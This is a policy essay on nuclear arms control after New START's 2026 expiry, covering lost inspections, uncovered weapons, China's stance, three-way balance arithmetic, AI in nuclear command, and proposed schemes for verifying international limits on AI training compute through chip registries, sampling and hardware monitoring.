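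In August 2022 Russia refused to let New START inspections resume, saying that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 Putin suspended the treaty and blamed American support for Ukraine. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, has a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid. Suspension suited Moscow because it could stop showing the Americans its forces while still promising to keep within the treaty's limits.

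| Date | Step | What the other side stopped learning |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both sides pause inspections | Whether the declared warhead count on a chosen missile was true |
| 2022 | Russia blocks inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission | Explanations of puzzling data |
| 28 February 2023 | Russia stops sending data and notifications | Russian warhead totals, numbers at each base, and movements of missiles |
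| 1 March 2023 | The United States stops its data updates | The same totals for American forces |
| 1 June 2023 | The United States withholds notifications | Changes in the status of American missiles and launchers |
| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expires | Nothing at once, but the promises not to hide weapons from satellites or interfere with them also lapse |

The two sides also stopped exchanging data from missile tests. Russia probably lost less information than the United States did, because American budgets and congressional hearings reveal a good deal about American forces.

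According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024, American officials still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But they could not confirm that it had stayed within 1,550 deployed warheads, and thought it might have exceeded that number slightly for part of the year. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549.

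Satellites cannot easily confirm a difference that small. If a submarine carrying 16 missiles with six warheads each enters long-term maintenance and its missiles are removed, 96 warheads leave the count until it returns to sea. The two countries used to notify each other of such changes. According to the report, even inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number, and the violations did not threaten American security.

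This record doesn't fit the end-date argument well. By 2024 the treaty had less than two years left and nobody was negotiating a successor, yet neither side had begun a large build-up. Perhaps both preferred mutual restraint, as in the stag hunt. A simpler explanation is that each side could see large changes by satellite and knew the other could respond with stored warheads.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called it badly negotiated and asked for a new one. For the first time since 1972, no treaty between the two countries limited their missiles, warheads or missile defences.

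In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss a press report that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi had informally agreed to stay within New START's limits for six months. Lewis points out that this arrangement would have no agreed definitions and no verification. For example, the US Navy disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines to comply with the treaty, apparently reversibly. Reopening them all would make room for 56 missiles, or about 220 to 280 warheads at the usual four or five each. Russia might not know how many of those warheads were aboard.

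In August, six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported that Moscow was still keeping to its moratorium. But a source told the paper that there was no dialogue with Washington and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

### Should Washington have accepted another year?

Critics of the treaty had good reasons to call it outdated. It limited the United States and Russia but not China, which was expanding its arsenal. It also left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of its newer long-range ones. Perry World House lists American worries about China, along with the war in Ukraine, among the main obstacles to an extension, and doubts that the Cold War model can work for three major nuclear powers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes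 China. Putin's offer did not restore inspections, so Washington would have had to accept limits it could not fully check.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, takes the opposite view in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He argues that accepting the offer would have allowed time to negotiate a replacement, and that Trump let the treaty expire without trying to. He now wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their forces and put no extra warheads on existing missiles and bombers.

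Moscow also blames Washington, though its account serves its own interests. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told a state outlet that the United States wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). In May, Putin and Xi Jinping jointly criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse (Gulf Today, 2026). The published excerpts of both statements omit that Russia had stopped the inspections.

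Much of the dispute depends on whether the United States needs more than 1,550 deployed warheads to deter Russia and China together. If it does, even a perfectly verified limit would have been harmful. Otherwise, keeping the limit for one more year would have done little harm. The cheating American officials suspected involved a small number of warheads, while without a limit each side could lawfully add hundreds. Washington could also have abandoned an informal promise at any time.

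On that reasoning, the offer was worth accepting for one year but probably not for five, because uncertainty about Russian warheads would have kept growing. The refusal has not yet brought China into negotiations. It may still do so, but ten months is long enough to show that expiry alone did not create sufficient pressure.

In an earlier gap, the two countries had no inspections for the 14 months between START I's expiry in December 2009 and New START's entry into force. However, the Moscow Treaty still limited their warheads, and their negotiators were already working on the replacement. An August 2026 overview in Коммерсантъ likewise contrasts the current gap with earlier collapses, which came with attempts to build something new.

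### The decline of inspection

The loss of New START is part of a longer trend. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the Uppsala University database into four levels of oversight: outside verification, unchecked self-reporting, consultation, and none. The largest group, nearly 40%, had no oversight.

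There were 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s, including New START. Researchers have called the collapse of the older inspection systems, including the INF Treaty's in 2019, the "Great Expiry".

The 40% figure is a share of agreements, not weapons, although one of the article's headings confuses the two. A minor border accord therefore counts as much as START I. An agreement without oversight can also still be effective. The Moscow Treaty had no verification measures of its own, but both sides made the cuts it required, and START I inspections continued for most of the time the Moscow Treaty was in force.

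The article's explanation, that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable, is less convincing than its count. Reagan's advisers were still arguing about Gorbachev's intentions three months before the INF Treaty, and that doubt was a reason to demand inspectors. The INF case better fits the article's claim elsewhere that the most durable systems arose when undetected cheating would have been disastrous and rivals had no other way to discover it.

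### From the review conference to Shenzhen

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. On 22 May 2026 their conference ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022.

American diplomacy with both rivals had also nearly stopped. Washington ended its regular talks with Moscow on nuclear stability after Russia invaded Ukraine. China met American officials on arms control in November 2023 but declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. On 20 October 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti that Russia and the United States discussed arms control only occasionally, on the sidelines of other events.

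Trump, Putin and Xi then met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement on nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the joint statement set out no steps toward limits.

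China showed two faint signs of movement. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building more. If his account is accurate, China was making an opening demand rather than refusing to bargain, but Trump said such a cut would be hard for him.

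The day before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear instructions to start talks among experts, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but it is less clear that they gave the instructions. Kimball points out that the United States, China and Russia have held a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

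According to Lenta.ru, Ryabkov said on 20 November that the meeting might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon. On 25 November Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, said diplomats would continue the work begun in Shenzhen. Life.ru reported that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks had yet been scheduled.

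## Listing the weapons, states and activities that no agreement covers

The talks that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen have not begun, and no treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons any of the nine nuclear-armed states may have. Some gaps opened when a treaty ended, so negotiators already have definitions and inspection methods for them. Other gaps have always existed, usually because the weapons are easy to hide or because a limit would have left one side at a lasting disadvantage.

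| Gap | Treaty cover | Main obstacle now | Leading proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Russian long-range missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | Lost in 2026 | Lack of will | A freeze, then a successor to New START |
| Land-based intermediate-range missiles | Lost in 2019; China never covered | Lack of will; unequal numbers | Mutual pledges not to deploy them |
| Missile defence | Lost in 2002 | Lack of will | American restraint |
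| Stored long-range warheads | Never | Secrecy | A pledge not to load them onto missiles |
| Non-strategic warheads | Never | Secrecy; unequal numbers | One limit on all warheads |
| Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and nuclear torpedo | Never | Lack of will | Inclusion in a successor to New START |
| Hypersonic weapons | Long-range ones until 2026 | Detection, since many can carry either kind of warhead | Counting them by range and launcher |
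| Conventional weapons able to hit nuclear forces | Never as a group | Lack of will | Restraint in targeting |
| The other seven arsenals | Never | Unequal numbers | A freeze by five nuclear powers |
| Production of bomb material in nuclear-armed states | No worldwide limit | Unequal stocks | A global ban on new production |
| Cyber interference with command systems | Only a duty to report some incidents | Detection | A pledge not to interfere |
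| AI in nuclear command | Only political statements | Detection; secrecy | A wider pledge of human control |

### Short-range weapons and the cuts of 1991

No treaty has limited non-strategic warheads as such. The largest cuts to them came from parallel promises. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, find that he was ready to do this even if Moscow did nothing in return. A failed coup that August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush also wanted to save money, and the US Navy already wanted to give up some of the weapons.

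Gorbachev replied eight days later, promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to put naval weapons into storage. In January 1992 President Yeltsin added that Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical weapons and halve its air-launched ones. These were political promises that neither side could verify, as Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*.

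The cuts were large but hard to measure. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stock in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. In 2007 a Russian general said his country had cut its air force's tactical weapons by 50% and its submarines' by 30%, but without a starting number, those percentages don't show how many weapons were cut or how many remained. Halving the whole stock, for example, would have left 6,000 warheads on the low estimate and 10,850 on the high one. Still, if Russia started with 12,000 and has fewer than 2,000 today, it has cut about 10,000 without a treaty.

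Today's stock is uncertain too. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026) cites an independent estimate of 1,477 non-strategic warheads and an American commander's figure of "up to 2,000". Kristensen and Korda put the number at 1,794 in January 2026. Most of the ships, aircraft and launchers that could deliver these warheads also carry conventional weapons, and Russia keeps the warheads in storage, so analysts have to guess how many warheads go with each kind of launcher. Kristensen and Korda assign 307 warheads to 822 launchers for air, coastal and missile defence. Assuming one warhead for every two launchers would give 411.

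People can therefore mistake a new estimate for new weapons. In 2020 the United States predicted a significant increase in Russia's non-strategic warheads, but that increase has not happened, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

The United States has only about 200 such weapons, with 100 to 120 of them in Europe. Liang reports that Thomas DiNanno of the State Department called the imbalance an "intolerable disadvantage". Russia says it needs the weapons to offset NATO's stronger conventional forces. The two governments discussed limits in 2020 but agreed on none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

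Another round of unilateral cuts looks unlikely. Bidgood and Revill point out that the Soviet Union had just finished modernising its forces in 1991, while every nuclear-armed state is modernising now. A government can also drop a unilateral promise without the notice a treaty requires. Kristensen and Korda say the United States is developing a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile in direct violation of a pledge it made in 1992. A Senate committee has also recommended new ground-launched and air-launched cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

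### Warheads in storage

New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. Kristensen and Korda estimate how many each country could add to its long-range forces.

| Long-range warheads | US deployed | US stored | Russian deployed | Russian stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 892 | 200 |
| For submarine missiles | 970 | 925 | 704 | 224 |
| For bombers | 300 | 505 | 200 | 386 |
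| Total | 1,670 | 1,830 | 1,796 | 810 |

The United States has about 1,000 more stored long-range warheads than Russia, and Russia has about 1,600 more non-strategic ones. A single limit on all warheads would let them trade these advantages. Under a limit of 3,500 each, for example, the United States would remove 200 warheads from its stockpile and Russia 900, and each could choose which kinds to keep. The freeze discussed in October 2020 would have covered all warheads. Inspectors would need to confirm that objects in storage are warheads, which no treaty has yet required.

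The Arms Control Association's proposed pledge not to load extra warheads would be easier to check, at least for missiles, because New START inspectors already knew how to count the warheads on them. The pledge would not limit stored warheads, but it would make them harder to use in a sudden build-up.

### New missiles and a torpedo

In October 2025 Russia said that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That is roughly an airliner's speed, but its nuclear engine lets it take long detours around defences. After a series of catastrophic failures, Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably several years from service. Russia also claimed a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, and the next month launched a submarine to carry it.

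New START counted ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, so it covered neither weapon. Satellites can photograph the submarine in port and Burevestnik's test sites, so detection isn't the main difficulty. Putin has presented these weapons as an answer to American missile defence, and Russia has little reason to give them up while those defences grow.

Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The warheads of long-range ballistic missiles already fly that fast, but the newer gliders and cruise missiles can also change course in flight. New START counted Russia's Avangard glider because a long-range ballistic missile carries it, so a future treaty could count similar weapons by their launchers. Shorter-range missiles are harder for a treaty to cover. China has the largest force of gliders, most of which carry only conventional warheads, and an outside observer cannot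 easily tell which ones are nuclear.

The same problem affects the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty once banned. Russia's Oreshnik can carry at least six re-entry vehicles, either nuclear or conventional. China, which never joined the treaty, has about 300 launchers for its DF-26 missile but only about 100 nuclear warheads for them. In a conventional war, an American strike on those launchers could unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons, and China might mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

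After the INF Treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying the missiles the treaty had banned. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich says the moratorium is over but argues that it slowed the arms race in Europe for a while. A mutual moratorium could do more, though the United States would still want it to include China.

### Missile defence and conventional strikes

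In January 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for much larger American air and missile defences. SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

Missile defences are a greater threat to a country with a small arsenal. If a tenth of each arsenal survived a first strike, Russia would have about 180 of its 1,796 deployed warheads left, and China would have 62 of its 620, assuming it had deployed them all. A defence that could stop 60 warheads would then block a third of Russia's retaliation and nearly all of China's. North Korea has about 60 warheads, so China could see even a US system built only to stop a North Korean attack as a threat to its own ability to retaliate.

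Conventional weapons can also weaken a nuclear force. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian long-range bombers, reducing the fleet from roughly 67 to about 60. The same year, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Neither attack led to nuclear use, but two cases are weak evidence that the next such attack wouldn't.

Governments want drones and precise missiles for ordinary wars and are unlikely to accept limits on them. A workable rule would probably have to restrict what governments may attack with them. Even that would be hard for Ukraine to accept, since Russia uses its nuclear-capable bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

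### Nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate each country's warheads in January 2026 as follows.

| Country | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
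| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | Not available | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Not available | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Not available | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Not available | 60 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the roughly 130 warheads added to military stockpiles over the year, largely because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate. China added about 20, and India and North Korea about 10 each.

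Several smaller arsenals will probably grow. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021 and stopped publishing its numbers. In March 2026 France said it would increase its arsenal and also stop disclosing its total. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

### Why China stays out

China's arsenal has grown from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 620, and it has built some 320 silos in three new fields. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States stockpiles today. Beijing's main public reason for refusing to join US-Russian talks is this gap (The Irish Times, *Of nuclear arms and men*, 2026). In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not take part in new negotiations, even as American officials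 prepared to meet a Chinese delegation in Geneva (Le Poidevin, *US meeting Russian and Chinese delegations for nuclear arms control talks*, 2026).

China has also refused most measures that would not limit its weapons, such as greater openness about its forces. Unequal numbers of weapons cannot fully explain these refusals. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a historical explanation in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). Wu argues that Washington and Moscow took up arms control because each feared a surprise attack, while China learned to see arms control as a way for stronger powers to hold China back.

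China decided to build a bomb in 1955 after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, the three countries negotiating the test ban tried to include China, which had not yet tested a weapon. When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had carried out far fewer tests than the United States. According to Wu, Chinese officials concluded that they should first build a force able to retaliate and keep it secret, and consider reassuring others later.

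Wu thinks this view should now change, because China's larger forces also create larger risks. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will see a shared interest in reducing those risks until they believe their weapons could survive a first strike. He therefore wants Washington to show restraint in missile defence and in weapons aimed at Chinese silos, and to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. In an earlier article, *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定*, he wrote that China would probably find it hard to avoid some form of arms control in the near future.

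The Soviet record partly supports Wu's argument, since Moscow refused inspectors when it had a few vulnerable missiles and admitted them when it had more than a thousand. But that change took about 30 years and required a leader who wanted it. Following Wu's advice would also require the United States to move first, with no guarantee that China would respond.

American officials explain the build-up differently. DiNanno (2026) told senators that China took advantage of the treaty limits on American and Russian forces to begin expanding its own. The timing fits this explanation and Wu's equally well. China's forces grew while New START was in force, but the treaty did not restrict the American missile defences and conventional weapons that worried Beijing.

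China's leading proposal is for every nuclear power to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China repeated its own promise in a November 2025 policy paper, published by China Daily. Washington tends to dismiss the idea because nobody can verify an intention. For decades, however, China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a sudden first strike difficult and its promise more believable. It may now have put about 34 warheads on missiles, and American officials say it is preparing to launch as soon as it detects an attack. The analyst Tong Zhao, also writing in Bidgood and Revill's annex, suggests asking Beijing about these doubts instead of dismissing the proposal.

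### Three powers and no balance

Two rivals can agree on equal numbers. With three, a government may want enough weapons to match both of the others at once. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the three countries' warheads, and suppose each wants at least as many as the other two combined:

*A* ≥ *B* + *C*, *B* ≥ *A* + *C*, *C* ≥ *A* + *B*

Adding these conditions gives *A* + *B* + *C* ≥ 2(*A* + *B* + *C*), which is possible only if none of the three countries has any warheads. If each starts with 1,000, each will want 2,000, and once all have 2,000, each will want 4,000. Two governments with this aim are enough to prevent a deal, because the first two conditions can both hold only if *C* is zero.

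Equal limits would work if each government were content to match its largest rival, but a government with two rivals has reason to want more, because they could attack together. Suppose each of the three countries has 500 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. One attacker could destroy 250 silos, but two acting together could destroy all 500. Submarines and mobile missiles reduce this danger, so a government with enough of them has less need to match its rivals' combined total.

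The Pentagon is reviewing how many long-range weapons it needs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. If the United States adds warheads because of China, Russia may add some too. India is building longer-range missiles aimed at China, and Pakistan watches India's arsenal, so the limits China would accept may depend on countries outside the talks.

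The Arms Control Association's proposed freeze starts from existing forces, so negotiators would not have to find a perfect balance, but its fairness depends on which forces are included.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines | 680 | 532 | 547 |
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

A freeze on launchers would leave the United States, Russia and China fairly equal but let China put more warheads on its missiles, as both superpowers did after SALT I. A freeze on warheads would hold China to about a sixth of the American total. Negotiators could combine a launcher limit with a rule of one warhead per silo missile. The United States already follows that rule, and China appears to follow it in its new silo fields. Russia would have to give up the most, because many of its land-based missiles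 carry several warheads.

### Bomb material, hacking and AI

The non-proliferation treaty stops most countries from making plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, but not the nuclear powers it recognises or the countries outside it. Governments have for decades discussed a worldwide ban on producing these materials for weapons, the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty. China says it supports negotiating one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*.

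Inspectors could check known plants with methods they already use elsewhere, although finding secret plants would be harder. The larger obstacle is that a ban on new production would leave old stocks in place. The United States has nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads in storage in Texas, so it could stop production for years without running short. Pakistan has long blocked formal talks on a ban because it would preserve India's larger stocks.

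Cyber interference with nuclear command systems is much harder to police. A hacker who breaks into a warning network to steal information may look the same as one preparing to disable it, and the victim may not know which government is responsible. Reporting the attack could also expose a weakness in the victim's defenses. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists cyberspace, along with AI and outer space, among the military fields that threaten nuclear stability.

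The 1971 accidents agreement requires Washington and Moscow to report some interference with their warning systems but doesn't ban it. The usual proposal for closing this gap is a pledge not to hack each other's nuclear command networks, but a government could break that pledge for years without getting caught.

On AI, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a non-binding political promise and did not define human control. Perry World House observes that governments find it easy to reject the idea of an algorithm launching weapons on its own but have made no formal commitments against it. Russia has preferred to set its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*.

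AI is more likely to be used in the steps before the final decision. Kristensen and Korda say it probably helps mainly with maintenance, training and routine monitoring at present, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm. If AI also begins to interpret warning data, a human could keep the final decision and still depend on its interpretation. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because the system showed only five missiles. An officer who received only an AI system's conclusion that an attack was under way would have fewer details to question. The American policy of May 2026 goes further than the Lima statement on this point, since it promises a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

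Inspectors could see that a person has to turn a launch key, but they could not tell how much that person relies on software, and the host country could change the software after they left. Perry World House suggests that an agreement could refer to the testing standards for commercial AI, which are already partly public. A government could then promise to meet a known standard without opening its command system to a rival, but the rival would have to trust that it had.

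## Working out what an AI agreement could count and check

Suppose the United States and China decided to limit the training of the largest AI models. Training, the computation that produces a model, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chips. The two governments would first have to choose something to count, as Washington and Moscow had to in 1969.

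### Units of account

| Unit | What outsiders can see | What it misses | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Output of a few factories; identifiers, during inspections | What the chips are doing | Quickly, as chips and algorithms improve |
| Data centres | Large buildings and their power supply | Small sites, and sites that work together | Quickly, if training spreads over many sites |
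| Training compute (total operations used) | Little without access to records | Later improvements to a model, and its use | Quickly, since the same result takes fewer operations each year |
| Model capabilities | Test results, if the tester has the real model | Undeclared models, and abilities the tests don't bring out | With each generation of models |
| Uses | Public products and visible effects | Secret uses | Slowly, though new uses keep appearing |

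*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the inputs to AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they need. Advanced chips are specialised and need a lot of space, whereas datasets and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses. Chips are therefore the closest AI equivalent to the missile launchers limited by SALT I. Inspectors can find and count them, although they are an imperfect measure of danger.

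Capabilities are closer than chips to what governments fear, such as help with building weapons. But a test covers only the model that its owner hands over. An agreement could count chips to learn where large models might exist and then test the models found there.

The simplest rule would cap the number of chips a country owns. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would only have to check that no large group was missing, without needing to know what the chips were computing. However, a cap would also restrict harmless work. A limit on training would let countries keep their chips, but inspectors would then have to distinguish training from other uses of the chips.

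### A fixed count of improving chips

MIRVs let both superpowers add thousands of warheads without adding launchers, and better algorithms could undermine a limit on chips in much the same way. If researchers learn to reach the same performance with a third of the computation, 100,000 chips can do what used to take 300,000, with no change in the declared count.

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given performance falls vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that it halves every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a yearly factor of 3 to 60. Direct comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, though the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

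Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the same job in the same time takes

100,000 / *g*ᵗ chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip, but may miss smaller ones. If the number of H100s needed for a job falls by a factor of *g* each year, a job that now needs 100,000 will need only 10,000 after log 10 / log *g* years.

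| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 33,300 | 11,100 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | 7 months |

The figure of 28 chips in the last row is a calculation, not a forecast, because efficiency gains from the largest training runs may not carry over to small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that these gains depend strongly on scale. For very small training runs, ten years of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with a published estimate of 22,000-fold for language models.

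The problem is worse than it was with MIRVs in two ways. The superpowers had to flight-test MIRVs where the other side's sensors could track them, so negotiators had a visible activity to ban, but researchers can test an algorithm indoors. Refitting missiles also took years, while a company can copy better software to all its chips almost at once.

The parties could lower the limit on a schedule, but each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under inspection. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, but they think verification could cover the most advanced models long enough for governments to prepare defences. The parties could also try to slow the development of better algorithms. Controls on compute alone would let progress continue through data and algorithms, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)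 examines how inspectors might check a ban on some kinds of research.

### Baker's chip accounts, 2023

In 2023, Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification, partly to see whether something similar could work for AI. In both fields, inspectors must check equipment that also has peaceful uses, protect secrets and expect governments to cheat skilfully. AI is harder to check in that computation leaves no trace like the uranium particles that inspectors look for in dust, but easier in that far fewer places make advanced chips than produce or process uranium.

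In Baker's hypothetical scheme, every advanced AI chip carries a unique identifier, and each country reports where its chips and chip-making machines are. Data-centre chips are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or briefly in transit. Inspectors name a random sample of identifiers, and the operator has to produce those chips. At the factories, instruments on the machines record how many chips are made, and inspectors watch the gates, as US inspectors once did at the Votkinsk missile plant. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against moving many chips to secret sites, and three against tampering with declared ones.

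Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a country declares 20 million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or one in 2,000. If inspectors ask to see 4,600 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If the country has moved 100,000 chips, a sample of 460 gives the same chance. Baker concludes that inspections would cost less than the IAEA's nuclear inspections or roughly the same, but "roughly the same" can mean up to ten times as much. As with missiles, the sample can't reveal chips that the country never declared.

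Baker recommends that researchers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and that governments set up a limited verification system early, with powers they can easily extend. Nuclear verification also began on a limited scale. The IAEA started with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. After the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, it could start taking dust samples at once under its existing powers, while the Additional Protocol needed each country's consent. That supports Baker's emphasis on flexible powers, though governments may be slower to sign an agreement whose demands can grow.

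### Six layers, 2025

Two years later, Baker and colleagues divided verification into four questions. Did the declared computation happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the country have chips it hasn't declared? A cheater would exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so strong checks on three can't make up for a weak check on the fourth.

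The scheme has six layers, each meant to help answer all four questions. The most revealing layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip would start only with approved system software and would keep a signed record of what it ran. But the record would come from the same chip that did the work, and security researchers have often broken such features. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

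Two further layers use separate devices, which engineers can design for security and add to existing chips. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. The strongest versions would require redesigning some of the equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

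The other devices are sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether the results matched, then check whether the declared work accounted for all the power used. If it accounted for only 70%, the operator would have to explain the rest. These measurements are imprecise, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

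The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They rely on people and need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing. If each of those 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would do so. But a government planning to cheat would choose its staff carefully, and with only 20 people the chance falls to 18%. Baker and colleagues also warn that as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

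The layers partly depend on one another. Chips that block forbidden work could make a secret data centre useless, but only if all its chips have that feature, so inspectors would still have to track down older chips without it. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but they don't say how long that would take.

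### What is ready and what is not

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives estimates. It catalogues dozens of verification methods and assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. The table matches some of these methods to the nuclear practices they resemble.

| Task | Nuclear practice | Counterpart for AI | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
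| Declarations | Data exchanges with serial numbers | Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under a year |
| Inspection | Counting missiles at a base | Counting chips and checking their identifiers | Under a year |
| Outside observation | Satellites | Satellites | Under a year |
| Tracking movements | Notifications | Chips that report their rough location | 2 to 4 years |
| Protection of secrets | Covers and information barriers | Tamper-proof devices beside the chips | 1 to 2 years to develop, then about a year to make and fit |
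| Undeclared sites | Gate monitoring at a missile plant | Gate monitoring at data centres, to stop chips leaving | Under two years |

The estimates date from November 2024, and the estimated time starts only when someone pays for the work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated physical inspection as usable now. It also cited a judgement that the most demanding audits, which are designed to detect active deception, were not yet feasible.

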